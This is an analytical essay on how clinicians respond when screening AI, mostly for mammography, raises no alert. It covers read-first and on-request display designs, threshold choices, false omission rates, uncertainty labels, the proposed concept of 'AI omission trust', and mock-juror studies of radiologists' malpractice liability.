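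Volunteers missed 29% of cancers when the marks appeared at once and 21% when the marks appeared after they had given a first answer. False alarms did not differ significantly. These percentages may be simple averages of the results for correctly marked, wrongly marked and unmarked cancers. If so, weighting those results by the number of cancers of each kind would narrow the gap to about 20% versus 17%.

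The gain came from cancers where the mark was in the wrong place. A volunteer who has already searched the whole film and found the cancer is unlikely to disregard it because a mark then appears elsewhere.

The same reasoning should apply to silent cases. During the first look, a reader doesn't know which films the software will leave unmarked, so she can't tell that cancer is especially rare on those films and has no reason to search them less carefully. In Kunar's experiment, cancer appeared on 1 in 10 films overall but on only 1 in 35 unmarked films. A reader who must answer before the marks appear searches every film as carefully as the higher rate warrants. In principle, then, read-first designs can help on silent cases.

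Kunar's results do not confirm this, because the difference between the two displays on unmarked cancers was not significant (p = 0.14). The experiment had 20 volunteers, who each saw 20 such cancers, so it could have missed a useful benefit. But the benefit may also have been small, for at least two reasons.

One objection to delayed display is that people may search less carefully when they know that help is coming. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, with volunteers doing a search task modelled on breast screening. According to Kunar, they found that people's gaze covered less of the image on the first look when CAD would follow than when it would not. Kunar argues that her own results count against this objection, because people found more cancers when they answered before seeing the CAD marks than when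 they saw the marks immediately. But she did not compare delayed marks with having no CAD, and people could search less than they would alone and still do better than those who see the marks immediately.

The other reason is that a reader who calls a spot suspicious may change her mind if the software then shows nothing. A programme could prevent this by letting the software add recalls but never cancel one. But it would then lose the reduction in unnecessary recalls that a silent detector provides, which was a large part of the benefit in some of the experiments with radiologists.

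### Correct marks that people reject

A drawback of answering first was that volunteers missed more of the correctly marked cancers, 11% compared with 6% when they saw the marks at once. Kunar suggests that once people had said a film was clear, they tended to defend that answer and dismiss the mark.

This drawback could outweigh the benefit if the software is good. Suppose an AI marks 90% of cancers correctly and radiologists who answer first miss five percentage points more of them. Their overall sensitivity would then fall by 4.5 points. To offset that, they would have to find 45 points more of the cancers that the AI leaves unmarked or marks wrongly, which is more than the drop the Nottingham team measured.

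Radiologists may be better than volunteers at reconsidering. In Germany, radiologists changed their minds in response to safety-net alerts, and 204 cancer diagnoses followed. Nobody knows how many of the alerts they rejected were correct, though. A programme that adopts a read-first design could limit the harm from wrong rejections by sending every rejected mark to a second radiologist. Kunar makes a similar suggestion.

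### Marks only on request

Some systems go further and show nothing unless the reader asks. In one version, she clicks on a spot that worries her, and the software displays its assessment of it. Until she clicks, a film on which the AI has found nothing looks the same as any other, so she has no reason to be reassured by a lack of marks.

Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tested this with an artificial search task modelled on screening, in which people looked for a letter T among Ls. Ordinary marks made people more likely to miss unmarked targets, especially when targets were rare (10% of displays). People who saw marks only on request missed no more unmarked targets than those who never had marks. This is the most encouraging laboratory result for silent cases, although a T among Ls leaves little room for doubt once someone has seen it.

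Two studies with mammograms also found benefits. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) reports that average sensitivity at low false-alarm rates rose from 25.1% without CAD to 34.8% with marks on request. In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013), readers scored 0.57 without CAD and 0.62 with marks on request, on a measure that credits them only for pointing to the right place. Ordinary marks made no difference. Both results are averages over all the cancers, so they don't show what happened when a reader asked about a real cancer and the software found nothing there. The absence of a mark might then persuade her more than an unmarked film would, because it concerns the specific spot she had doubts about.

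Showing marks only on request also can't help with a cancer the reader never notices, and people may not ask for them. In another of Kunar's experiments, volunteers could choose to see all the marks after giving a first answer, but did so on only 34% of films. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, though they raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). Drew's volunteers earned points for good performance, which Kunar thinks may have encouraged them to use the software more.

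### The cost in reading time

Kunar's volunteers spent 1.25 seconds on the first look and half a second on the second, so looking again added about 40% to their viewing time. That proportion probably doesn't apply to radiologists, who spend much longer on a film. In the 2010 study of marks on request, average reading time was 85.9 seconds per case with CAD and 84.7 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

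In the more recent Dutch eye-tracking study, radiologists chose when to show the AI's marks. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports no evidence that overall reading time differed with and without AI. *Sharper Screening* suggests that searching before the marks appear may help limit automation bias. But the radiologists had already seen the AI's risk category, so their first look was not independent of the AI. The study also compared reading with and without AI, so it did not test whether showing the marks early or late made a difference.

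For silent cases, the larger drawback of reading first is probably the lost time savings. If the risk category stays hidden until radiologists have answered, they will probably lose the roughly five seconds that the Dutch radiologists saved on each low-risk mammogram. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, that adds up to about 12 hours of reading time across the 8,952 silent cases, which include six cancers.

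## Lower thresholds and an "uncertain" category

Unlike delaying the AI's output, lowering its operating threshold reduces the number of cancers it misses, because some cancers that now score just below the threshold would get a mark. But many healthy women score in the same range, and they would get marks too.

### The price of a lower threshold

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran the AI program Transpara on 26,693 mammograms that radiologists had read without AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*. When they counted only the program's "elevated risk" category as positive, it had a sensitivity of 74.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. When they also counted "intermediate risk" as positive, sensitivity rose to 94.0% and specificity fell to 58.6%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 women, 60 of them with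 cancer.

| | Flags elevated risk only | Flags intermediate risk too |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations flagged | 1,410 | 4,170 |
| Flagged examinations per cancer | 32 | 74 |
| Silent examinations | 8,590 | 5,830 |
| Cancers among them | 15 | 4 |
| Risk of cancer after a silent result | 1 in 560 | 1 in 1,600 |

The lower threshold flags about 12 more cancers and 2,750 more healthy women. In the study itself, the negative predictive value rose only from 99.8% to 99.9%, so a buyer comparing products on that figure would hardly notice the difference.

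The extra marks would probably not add much reading time. In Nottingham, films with four or more prompts took nine seconds longer to read than films with none. If every newly flagged examination took nine seconds longer, reading all 10,000 would take seven more hours. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports a mean of 41 seconds per reading in Norway. At that rate, 10,000 examinations would take 114 hours, so seven more hours would be an increase of about 6%.

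Unnecessary recalls could take much more time. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each woman recalled. If the new marks led radiologists to recall one in 100 of the newly flagged women, that would add 28 hours. The marks might not have this effect, since the Nottingham readers recalled fewer healthy women with prompts than without.

The benefit is also smaller than 12 cancers. Suppose a reader would find five of the 12 without AI, but misses half of those five because the AI didn't mark them. Marking all 12 would then prevent two or three misses, plus however many of the other seven the marks help her notice.

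### When no doctor reads the silent cases

Some proposed systems remove the human check on silent cases. No clinician can then be falsely reassured, but nobody can catch the AI's misses either, so the choice of threshold matters even more.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, simulated such a system for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes), retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) and age-related macular degeneration (damage to the central retina). Working without AI, three retina specialists had each graded 6,904 photographs from a Seoul hospital. The researchers then changed a specialist's answer to "negative" wherever VUNO's program found no sign of the disease. They judged each specialist against the other two and left out photographs on which those two disagreed. At least one author is affiliated with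 VUNO.

| Disease | Sensitivity, specialists alone | Sensitivity with AI triage | Photographs a specialist still reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 91.7% | 88.4% | 7% to 8% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 98.1% | 98.1% | 12% |
| Macular degeneration | 85.7% | 84.5% | 14% to 17% |

The study counted a specialist's detection as correct only if the other two had also seen the disease, so the cases that triage missed were ones on which all three agreed. The published rates imply that triage missed 15 of 417 photographs with diabetic retinopathy, eight of 552 with macular degeneration and none of 305 with vein occlusion. The program therefore caught about 96% of the agreed cases of diabetic retinopathy, although its threshold was meant to catch 99%. A threshold chosen on one set of patients may miss more disease in another.

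Park and colleagues then tried thresholds meant to reach 99.5% sensitivity. For diabetic retinopathy, the loss of sensitivity shrank from about three percentage points to about one, and specialists had to read only about one more photograph in every 100. For macular degeneration, the change recovered little of the lost sensitivity, and the share of photographs specialists had to read rose to between 18% and 22%.

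A lower threshold helps only if the missed cases scored just below the old one. The researchers looked at 12 diseased photographs that the program had found negative for all three diseases. Seven were labelled as macular degeneration, but three of those showed patches of damage from severe short-sightedness. The specialists may have chosen the nearest label because the grading form had no option for other abnormalities. A program looking for macular degeneration could reasonably give these eyes a low score.

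Even so, a specialist would have noticed that something was wrong with them. When the program finds none of its three diseases, the eye may still have another, such as glaucoma, which the study did not cover. Changing the thresholds for the three diseases cannot make the program detect others.

### Gross and net false omission rates

The only extra cases missed without a human check are those a human would have caught. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) separate these cases from the rest in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. Their gross false omission rate is the ordinary share of women the AI cleared who have cancer. Their net rate excludes cancers that radiologists also missed.

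They calculated both rates for 114,229 screening mammograms from one Californian centre, using Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of cancer over the next year. At a threshold of 0.20, which gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, Mirai ruled out three quarters of the mammograms. The mammograms it ruled out included 223 cancers. Radiologists had recalled 141 of these and missed 82.

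| Mirai threshold | Examinations ruled out | Cancers among them | Recalled by radiologists | Gross rate | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 0.26% | 0.17% |
| 0.10 | 63,927 (56%) | 123 | 75 | 0.19% | 0.12% |
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| 0.02 | 11,287 (10%) | 3 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.02% |

If radiologists still read the silent cases, the 141 cancers at the 0.20 threshold are also the most they could miss because of false reassurance. If the lack of an alert led them to miss half, that would be about 70 cancers.

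The lower the threshold goes, the more reading time radiologists need for each additional cancer returned to them. Lowering it from 0.20 to 0.05 returns 111 of the cancers, and radiologists have to read about 400 more examinations for each. At the Norwegian average of 41 seconds per examination, that is four and a half hours per cancer. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.02 returns another 28, at about 12 hours each.

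Radiologists might also read the remaining mammograms better if there were fewer of them and a larger share showed cancer. Bernstein and colleagues therefore calculate an adjusted net rate. At the 0.20 threshold, radiologists had missed 66 cancers among the examinations that the AI would still send to them. If they found 30% of these, or about 20, the net loss would fall from 141 to 121. The 30% is hypothetical, but even finding all 66 would not make up for the loss of 141. At the 0.05 threshold, finding 30 of the 129 cancers they had missed, or 23%, would be enough to offset the loss.

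A Spanish trial of 31,301 women suggests that gains of this kind are possible (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). It compared standard double reading with a system in which nobody read the examinations Transpara rated low risk, about two thirds of the total, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The detection rate was 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women with this system and 6.3 with standard reading, and the recall rates were 5.5% and 4.8%. But the overall detection rate doesn't show how many findable cancers were among the unread examinations.

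It is also hard to prove that a particular threshold is safe. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to keep cancers above the threshold and calculated an upper limit, with 99% confidence, on the cancer rate among the cases it dismissed. On 5,997 Canadian cases, 149 of them with cancer, the model could dismiss only 19.7% if it had to keep 98% of the cancers. That allows two cancers among about 1,180 dismissed women, a rate of 0.17%, but the usual formula gives an upper limit of about 0.7%. Ordinary screening finds cancer in less than 0.7% of all women screened, though cancer was about four times as common in this dataset. A hospital would need far more cases to show that its own dismissed group was safe.

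### Saying when a negative is unreliable

Lowering the threshold still means trusting every score below it equally. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center says a score doesn't always reflect the AI's certainty, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. In RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), she describes a system that estimates uncertainty separately from the score. The AI decides alone only when its estimated uncertainty is low, and two radiologists read all the other mammograms.

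Verboom's team set the thresholds on half of 41,469 Dutch examinations and tested the system on the other half. The AI classed 38% of the test examinations as certain. Its AUC was 0.96 on those and 0.87 on the rest, so the uncertainty estimate identified the examinations that the AI judged less well. The system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 for double reading.

Only one cancer that radiologists had found at screening would have been missed because the AI was wrongly certain, a ductal carcinoma in situ that one of the two original radiologists had also missed. The AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. That is encouraging, because the women whose cancers Lunit's program missed in South Korea were also younger than average, and dense tissue was the most common reason for the misses.

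In Verboom's system, radiologists don't read the examinations on which the AI is certain. Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented a different approach at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, in which the AI's guidance has three zones for reliable positive, reliable negative and uncertain results. In the uncertain zone, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement. In *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with the three zones, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly.

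Hall's summary gives 93% instead of 95%. The difference may be a single reading, since the three sensitivities match 57, 44 and 37 out of 60, and 56 out of 60 is 93%. If so, the study may have had as few as 60 readings of cancers for each method. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, told Hall that larger reader studies are needed.

The negative predictive values were 94.6% with the three zones, 71.1% with standard AI and 66.4% without AI. Without AI, then, about a third of the women whom readers cleared had cancer, which could happen only in a heavily enriched test set. The figures fit a set in which about half the women had cancer. The last column of the table applies the accuracy this would imply to a cancer rate of six per 1,000.

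| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value in the study | Negative predictive value in screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.7% | 66.4% | 99.7% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% | 99.8% |
| Three zones | 95% | 94.6% | 99.97% |

The 28-point advantage over unaided reading shrinks to about 0.3 points, because nearly every woman who attends screening is healthy. The gain in sensitivity would still matter a great deal if it held up in practice.

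*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, a study of data from the Middle East, also tested two alternatives to telling radiologists to rely on themselves in uncertain cases, which were letting the AI decide and combining its decision with the radiologist's. Combining the decisions raised the AUC from 0.83 without AI to 0.88.

### Would a "reliable negative" label deepen reliance?

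Bahl told Hall that the three zones could support "more selective rather than uniform reliance on AI". The label is therefore meant to make radiologists rely more on the negatives that carry it. Whether they miss more cancers as a result depends on how many of the AI's misses get the label and whether radiologists search the uncertain cases more carefully.

Suppose a radiologist working without AI would find 10 of the cancers that an AI misses, but she overlooks five of them when she sees that the AI has raised no alert. With the new labels, suppose she overlooks every cancer labelled a reliable negative and none of those labelled uncertain. She then does better only if fewer than five of the 10 are labelled reliable. She may also overlook some of the uncertain ones. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians left more conditions untreated when the AI openly deferred to them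 than when they had no AI.

Radiologists in everyday practice don't automatically pass everything an AI calls low risk. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes 24,520 examinations at Johns Hopkins, of which Transpara rated 61% as low risk. The radiologists recalled 8.5% of these low-risk women and found eight cancers among them, or about one for every 160 recalls. Allegretto gives no comparable figures for low-risk women before the AI was introduced, so it is unclear whether the radiologists would have found more cancers without the label. The label in this study was also "low risk", which is a weaker claim than "reliable negative".

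To test whether the label itself does harm, researchers could take cancers that an AI has missed and randomly assign different radiologists to read each one with no AI, with an ordinary silent result, with a "reliable negative" label or with an "uncertain" label. They would count the cancers missed under each condition, since a single sensitivity for the whole system could hide losses among the reliable negatives. They should also record where radiologists look and whether they note a suspicious spot before passing the case, to tell whether a radiologist cut the search short or saw the cancer and dismissed it.

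Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 50% to 35% would take about 170 readings of cancers under each label, and more once the researchers allow for differences between readers and between films. The radiologists would also need to use the system on many ordinary cases first. If the label is usually right, they will learn to trust it, but a short experiment in which half the women have cancer would give them little chance to do so.

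## The "AI omission trust" proposal and the question of blame

Bahl and her colleagues want radiologists to rely more on the negative results that their system labels reliable. Karraz and Shahin, two information technology researchers in Syria, see reliance on negative results as a danger in itself. In August 2026 they proposed the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low-risk result "as positive evidence of clinical safety", regardless of what the clinician knows about how often the system misses disease. They argue that it differs from automation bias, that a standard remedy for that bias cannot prevent it, and that the harm it causes leaves no trace of the AI.

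AI omission trust is part of a larger framework for evaluating how clinical AI affects decisions and patient safety. Karraz and Shahin built the framework from 52 publications and collected no data of their own. They say nobody has yet validated the concept, and that researchers still need to find out whether they can measure it and distinguish it from similar tendencies.

### The theory behind it

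The idea rests partly on signal detection theory, which describes how people and instruments tell a signal from noise. If a clinician trusts a detector to catch disease, she will take its silence as a sign that there is no disease. Karraz and Shahin infer that the danger grows as clinicians trust AI systems more. That could well happen if trust rises while the AI stays the same, since clinicians seldom hear about the cases it missed.

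But if trust rises because the AI has improved, readers also have fewer AI misses to overlook. In the screening example, the AI misses six of 60 cancers. Suppose a reader would find three of those six without AI, but overlooks half of the three because the AI is silent. If an update raises the AI's sensitivity to 95%, it misses only three cancers, and she would find one or two of them without AI. Even if she stopped checking silent cases, she would overlook no more cancers because of the AI's silence than before.

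Karraz and Shahin also draw on research into cognitive closure, the wish to settle a question and stop thinking about it. A hurried clinician may stop looking after a negative result. The Australian prescribing experiment supports part of this, because fewer students looked up the unsafe drug when the software failed to warn them. The students had no time limit, though, so hurry can't be the whole explanation. Stopping early also doesn't explain why some radiologists notice a suspicious spot and then dismiss it.

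The third basis is the finding that people blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. Karraz and Shahin extend this to software, arguing that investigators can point to an AI's wrong advice, but if the AI raises no alert, they will see only a clinician who missed a diagnosis. The extension is loose, because a psychological bias about blame has little bearing on what a hospital's computers store.

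Their definition also needs care, because a missing alert is evidence of health, and a clinician who treats it that way is mistaken only if she gives it too much weight. Karraz and Shahin suggest measuring omission trust by comparing how often clinicians check independently when the AI is silent with how often they check when working without AI. But a clinician who gave the silence its proper weight would also check less, so she would score as having the problem.

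They also suggest varying how often the AI misses disease and observing whether clinicians become more vigilant, which is a better test. If clinicians check no more carefully when the AI misses half of all cancers than when it misses a tenth, they are ignoring the miss rate. Readers in the 2004 British experiment seem to have ignored it when the software began to miss far more cancers.

### How new the idea is

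Karraz and Shahin argue that automation bias occurs only when an AI makes a recommendation that the clinician can evaluate. Researchers have used the term more broadly since the 1990s. Skitka included omission errors, as did Parasuraman and Manzey in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* applies the same definition to clinical software. The 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as "reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal".

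Karraz and Shahin are also wrong to say that nobody has investigated the effect directly. The 2004 mammography experiment and the 2017 prescribing experiment both compared people working with a silent aid to people working without one. As a first step, Karraz and Shahin recommend planting false negatives in simulated radiology cases. Bernstein and colleagues did this in 2023, with four cancers labelled "Normal".

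The "AI omission trust" proposal may still be right that people can trust an AI's silence without also trusting its alerts. The error counts don't settle this. Lyell and colleagues found that students missed unsafe drugs somewhat more often than they obeyed false alerts, but the difference was significant in only one of three conditions. Skitka's students showed the opposite pattern, following 65% of the aid's wrong instructions and missing 41% of the events on which it was silent. Neither comparison shows whether the same people made both kinds of error.

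Better evidence comes from the Warwick laboratory, where a strong warning reduced false alarms on marked healthy films but made no significant difference to misses on unmarked ones. If a warning can change how people respond to marks without changing how they respond to the absence of marks, the two responses are probably at least partly separate. But Meyer had already distinguished them in 2001, calling the first compliance and the second reliance.

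The word "trust" may also mislead. Alberdi and colleagues suggested in 2009 that the mere presence of an aid could make people try less hard, as they sometimes do when they share a task with others. This effect, called social loafing, doesn't require a high opinion of the aid, so lowering clinicians' trust in the AI might not, on its own, reduce how much disease they miss when it raises no alert.

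### Deciding before the AI's result appears

One remedy for automation bias is to make clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice. Karraz and Shahin think this can't work against omission trust, because a silent AI gives no advice, so there is no point at which to require a judgement. They imagine a radiology department whose AI catches 95% of lung nodules. When the AI flags a chest X-ray, the radiologist must record her own assessment before seeing what it found. The rule doesn't apply to X-rays the AI leaves unflagged, and she looks at those less carefully.

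The problem there is the department's rule. A radiologist who has to record an assessment only for flagged X-rays can tell whether the AI has found something by whether she is asked for an assessment. If she had to record one for every X-ray, she would judge the unflagged ones before knowing that the AI had not flagged them. In Kunar's experiment with delayed marks, the benefit for unmarked cancers was not statistically significant, so this change may not help much, but a department could still try it.

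Karraz and Shahin recommend that in high-risk settings the software should prompt clinicians to check independently even when it has found nothing. This also requires clinicians to judge silent cases themselves, but it is probably a weaker method, because they have already seen the reassuring result by then.

A radiologist who records her decision before seeing the AI's result may still drop her suspicion when the AI finds nothing. The procedure for CAD forbade this, and Alberdi and colleagues called it "explicit diagnostic misuse". If the software stores her decisions from before and after she sees the result, a hospital can count how often clinicians drop a suspicion when the AI finds nothing and check later whether those patients had the disease.

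The objection has more force on a hospital ward, where a silent monitor requires no decision from anyone. Even there, nurses could record at each routine set of observations whether the patient worries them, before the software shows its score. This would take time, and some nurses would soon fill in the answer out of habit.

### Miss rates on the screen

Karraz and Shahin would also like the screen to show, beside each negative result, how often the AI misses disease in patients like this one, and whether the patient resembles those in its training data. They believe companies already have this information and need only pass it on. But for many groups of patients, nobody will have enough data. Suppose a hospital has records of 50 cancers in younger women with dense breasts, and the AI missed five of them. The miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. If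 six in every 1,000 of these women have cancer, even this rough estimate would take more than 8,000 examinations.

A miss rate is also the wrong number to show beside a negative result, and the false omission rate for the patient's group would be more useful. A reader who saw "misses 10% of cancers" could easily think the patient had a 10% chance of cancer, when her risk in the screening example is about 1 in 1,500.

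### Does the harm leave a trace?

Karraz and Shahin call the harm "constitutively unattributable" because the system "produced no output to log". But their definition of omission trust covers low-risk scores and "no findings" results, which are outputs that software can store. Transpara and Epic's sepsis model, for example, give low-risk patients a score. Karraz and Shahin also write that every existing estimate of how AI affects safety is based only on its positive outputs. But the Swedish MASAI trial counted interval cancers in all the women it screened with AI, including those with low scores.

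Investigators can often establish that the AI missed a cancer, but a log of its scores doesn't show why the radiologist missed it too. She may have trusted the negative result, or the cancer may have been so faint that she would have missed it anyway. Experiments can estimate how many cancers radiologists miss because the AI raised no alert, but there may be no way to know whether this happened in an individual patient's case.

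Karraz and Shahin make a stronger case about incident reports. If the form has no question about software, a hospital will record a missed diagnosis as a purely human error. Some hospitals may also store too little about what the AI did. *Radiologist burnout* mentions that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings in their image archives. If such a record holds only marks, an empty one could mean that the AI found nothing, that it never ran or that someone deleted the result.

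### How mock jurors assign blame

A stored negative result could also become evidence in a malpractice case. Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment with "Normal" labels, and Grayson Baird tested how jurors might respond to it in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 members of the public, who each read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story. The table, based on AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, shows the share who decided that the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care.

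| What the jurors learned about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had also missed the bleed, jurors blamed the radiologist slightly less often than when there was no AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). AuntMinnie concludes that the AI's miss neither helped nor harmed the defence, but a modest benefit is still possible because each group had only about 130 people. Averaged over the two stories, blame was four percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about eight.

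This result complicates Karraz and Shahin's account, in which the clinician takes the blame because nobody can see the AI's part in the error. These jurors knew that the AI had missed the finding and blamed the radiologist about as often anyway. Better records might therefore do little to shift blame away from clinicians. However, the jurors judged only the radiologist, so the study can't show how they would have divided responsibility between her and the software company.

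Telling jurors the AI's error rate made more difference. When they learned that only 1% of the AI's negative results were wrong, blame for the missed bleed fell to 34%, well below the level without AI. The fall was smaller for lung cancer and could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that hearing about the AI's mistakes made jurors more forgiving of human ones. Jurors may also have reasoned that the bleed must have been very hard to see if such accurate software missed it.

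But software with a 1% false omission rate can still miss many bleeds. Suppose 2% of brain scans show a bleed, and the AI catches only half of them, with a specificity of 95%. About 1% of its negative results would then be wrong. The defence could tell the jury that the AI's negative results are right about 99% of the time, and the patient's lawyer could reply that it misses half of all bleeds. Both would be telling the truth. Jurors who heard both figures might be much less lenient than those in the experiment.

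### Whether a silent AI gives legal cover

In these experiments, agreeing with a silent AI did little to protect a radiologist from being found liable unless the jury also heard that the AI's error rate was low. Disagreeing with a correct alert made the jury more likely to find the radiologist liable. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird said that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you".

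That incentive applies mainly to alerts. A radiologist who suspects cancer when the AI is silent sends the patient for further tests. If she is wrong, the patient suffers unnecessary worry and perhaps a biopsy, but there is no missed cancer to sue over. If she agrees with the AI and misses a cancer, about half or more of the mock jurors would find against her. So fear of being sued over a missed cancer gives her no good reason to drop a suspicion just because the AI is silent.

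Jurors blamed radiologists most for missing something the AI had found, so a radiologist worried about lawsuits might still spend more time on flagged cases and search those the AI didn't flag less carefully. She might also believe, wrongly, that the AI's agreement protects her. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* also describes legal uncertainty over whether responsibility for a false negative should fall on the physician who relied on the system or on developers who may not have tested it adequately.

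*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, also from Bernstein and Baird's team, reports an experiment on whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects blame. In it, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. In the second version, the radiologist both read the scan twice and made a decision before seeing the AI's result, so it is unclear which difference mattered to jurors.

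AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) cautions that nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce blame when the AI misses the finding. In an interview, AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein acknowledged that the extra reading takes time and said each practice would have to weigh that time against the legal risk. If a hospital adopted double reading to protect itself from lawsuits, every case without an AI alert would also get a first read without the AI's influence.

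The same procedure could create damaging evidence against radiologists. Suppose a radiologist decides to recall a woman, then sees that the AI has found nothing and clears her. If she turns out to have cancer, the record will show that the radiologist suspected it but did not recall her. Radiologists who know this may be less willing to drop a suspicion after a silent result, which would catch some cancers that would otherwise be missed but also lead to more unnecessary recalls.

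All these jurors judged short written stories, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors. Some countries would not use a jury at all. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, point out that some legal systems rely on court-appointed experts to determine liability. Such experts may be better placed than a jury to ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the finding without AI.

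### Records and incident reports

To learn how often clinicians miss disease when the AI raises no alert, a hospital first has to keep the AI's negative results. The record should include the score, the threshold, the software version and what the clinician saw on the screen. Running the current software on an old image is a poor substitute, because an update may have changed the result. If the share of cases without an alert jumped after an update, a full record could also let staff notice within days, long before any missed cancers came to light.

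Karraz and Shahin propose adding three questions to reports of missed diagnoses: whether an AI was in use, what result it gave, and whether the clinician checked independently if that result was negative. Staff could answer the first two from the log. The third is harder to answer, since few clinicians will write that they didn't check. Reading times and first decisions would be better evidence, though a short reading time doesn't prove carelessness. Hospitals also can't use incident reports to work out how common such misses are, because a report is filed only when somebody notices a miss.

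Screening programmes can search more systematically by looking up the AI's result for every interval cancer and reviewing the earlier mammogram. A single clinic would find few relevant cases. At the rate in the Swedish trial, 10,000 screened women would have about 16 interval cancers within two years. If 55% of those scored below the AI's top category, as in the Norwegian data, and 20% to 30% of these were plainly suspicious on the earlier mammogram, the clinic would find two or three. The radiologist might have missed even these without AI. Programmes would need to pool their results and compare them with interval cancers from before they introduced AI. They should also mix the earlier mammograms with those of healthy women, so that reviewers don't know who developed cancer.

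### Re-reading silent cases and testing the AI locally

Re-reading a random sample of silent cases avoids the wait for interval cancers, but it is inefficient where disease is rare. If the reader in the screening example finds three of the six cancers among the silent cases, the three missed cancers are spread over nearly 9,000 women. Re-reading 1,000 of those mammograms would take about 11 hours at the average Norwegian reading speed, and only about one mammogram in 3,000 would contain a missed cancer.

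Concentrating on scores just below the threshold would be more productive. In the Norwegian study by Hovda and colleagues, examinations with AI scores between the 80th and 90th percentiles had about one interval cancer per 360 women, compared with one per 1,500 in the lowest-scoring half. A programme should still include some very low scores, or it would never find the cancers that the AI scored lowest. Random samples are more practical for common conditions. In the emergency department described earlier, about 3% of bone X-rays with no alert showed a fracture, so a sample of 300 would contain about nine, including any the doctors had already found.

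Local test sets can show whether the AI has become worse. Hall quotes Clauser as recommending that local checks use a separate set of images representative of each institution's own patients. With 100 cancers in the set, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would mean ten more missed cancers. At six cancers per 1,000 women, a hospital would need to screen about 17,000 women to collect 100 cancers. The set should include interval cancers, because a set of only cancers that radiologists had found at screening would make the AI look more sensitive than it is.

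Clauser is also concerned about updates to the mammography machine, which can change the images the AI receives. A hospital can't detect this kind of problem by rerunning the AI on old images, since those came from the machine before the update. It would have to keep adding new images, and it might wait a long time for enough of them to show cancer.

Testing the AI doesn't show whether clinicians still check its silent cases properly. Karraz and Shahin worry that clinicians who rarely make an independent judgement will gradually lose the ability, and so depend on the AI even more. They recommend monitoring clinicians' skills over many years. A hospital could do this by having radiologists regularly read some cases from the same test set without AI. It could also have them read cancers the AI is known to miss, with and without its results, to see whether its silence affects their decisions.

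Clinicians may resist keeping this many records if lawyers can obtain them. Bernstein and colleagues suspected in 2023 that radiologists are reluctant to contradict an AI result that stays on file, although their evidence was weak. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* favours compensating patients without requiring them to prove fault. Under such a scheme, clinicians might report misses on silent cases more openly, but a patient's claim would no longer give anyone a reason to investigate whether the AI had contributed.
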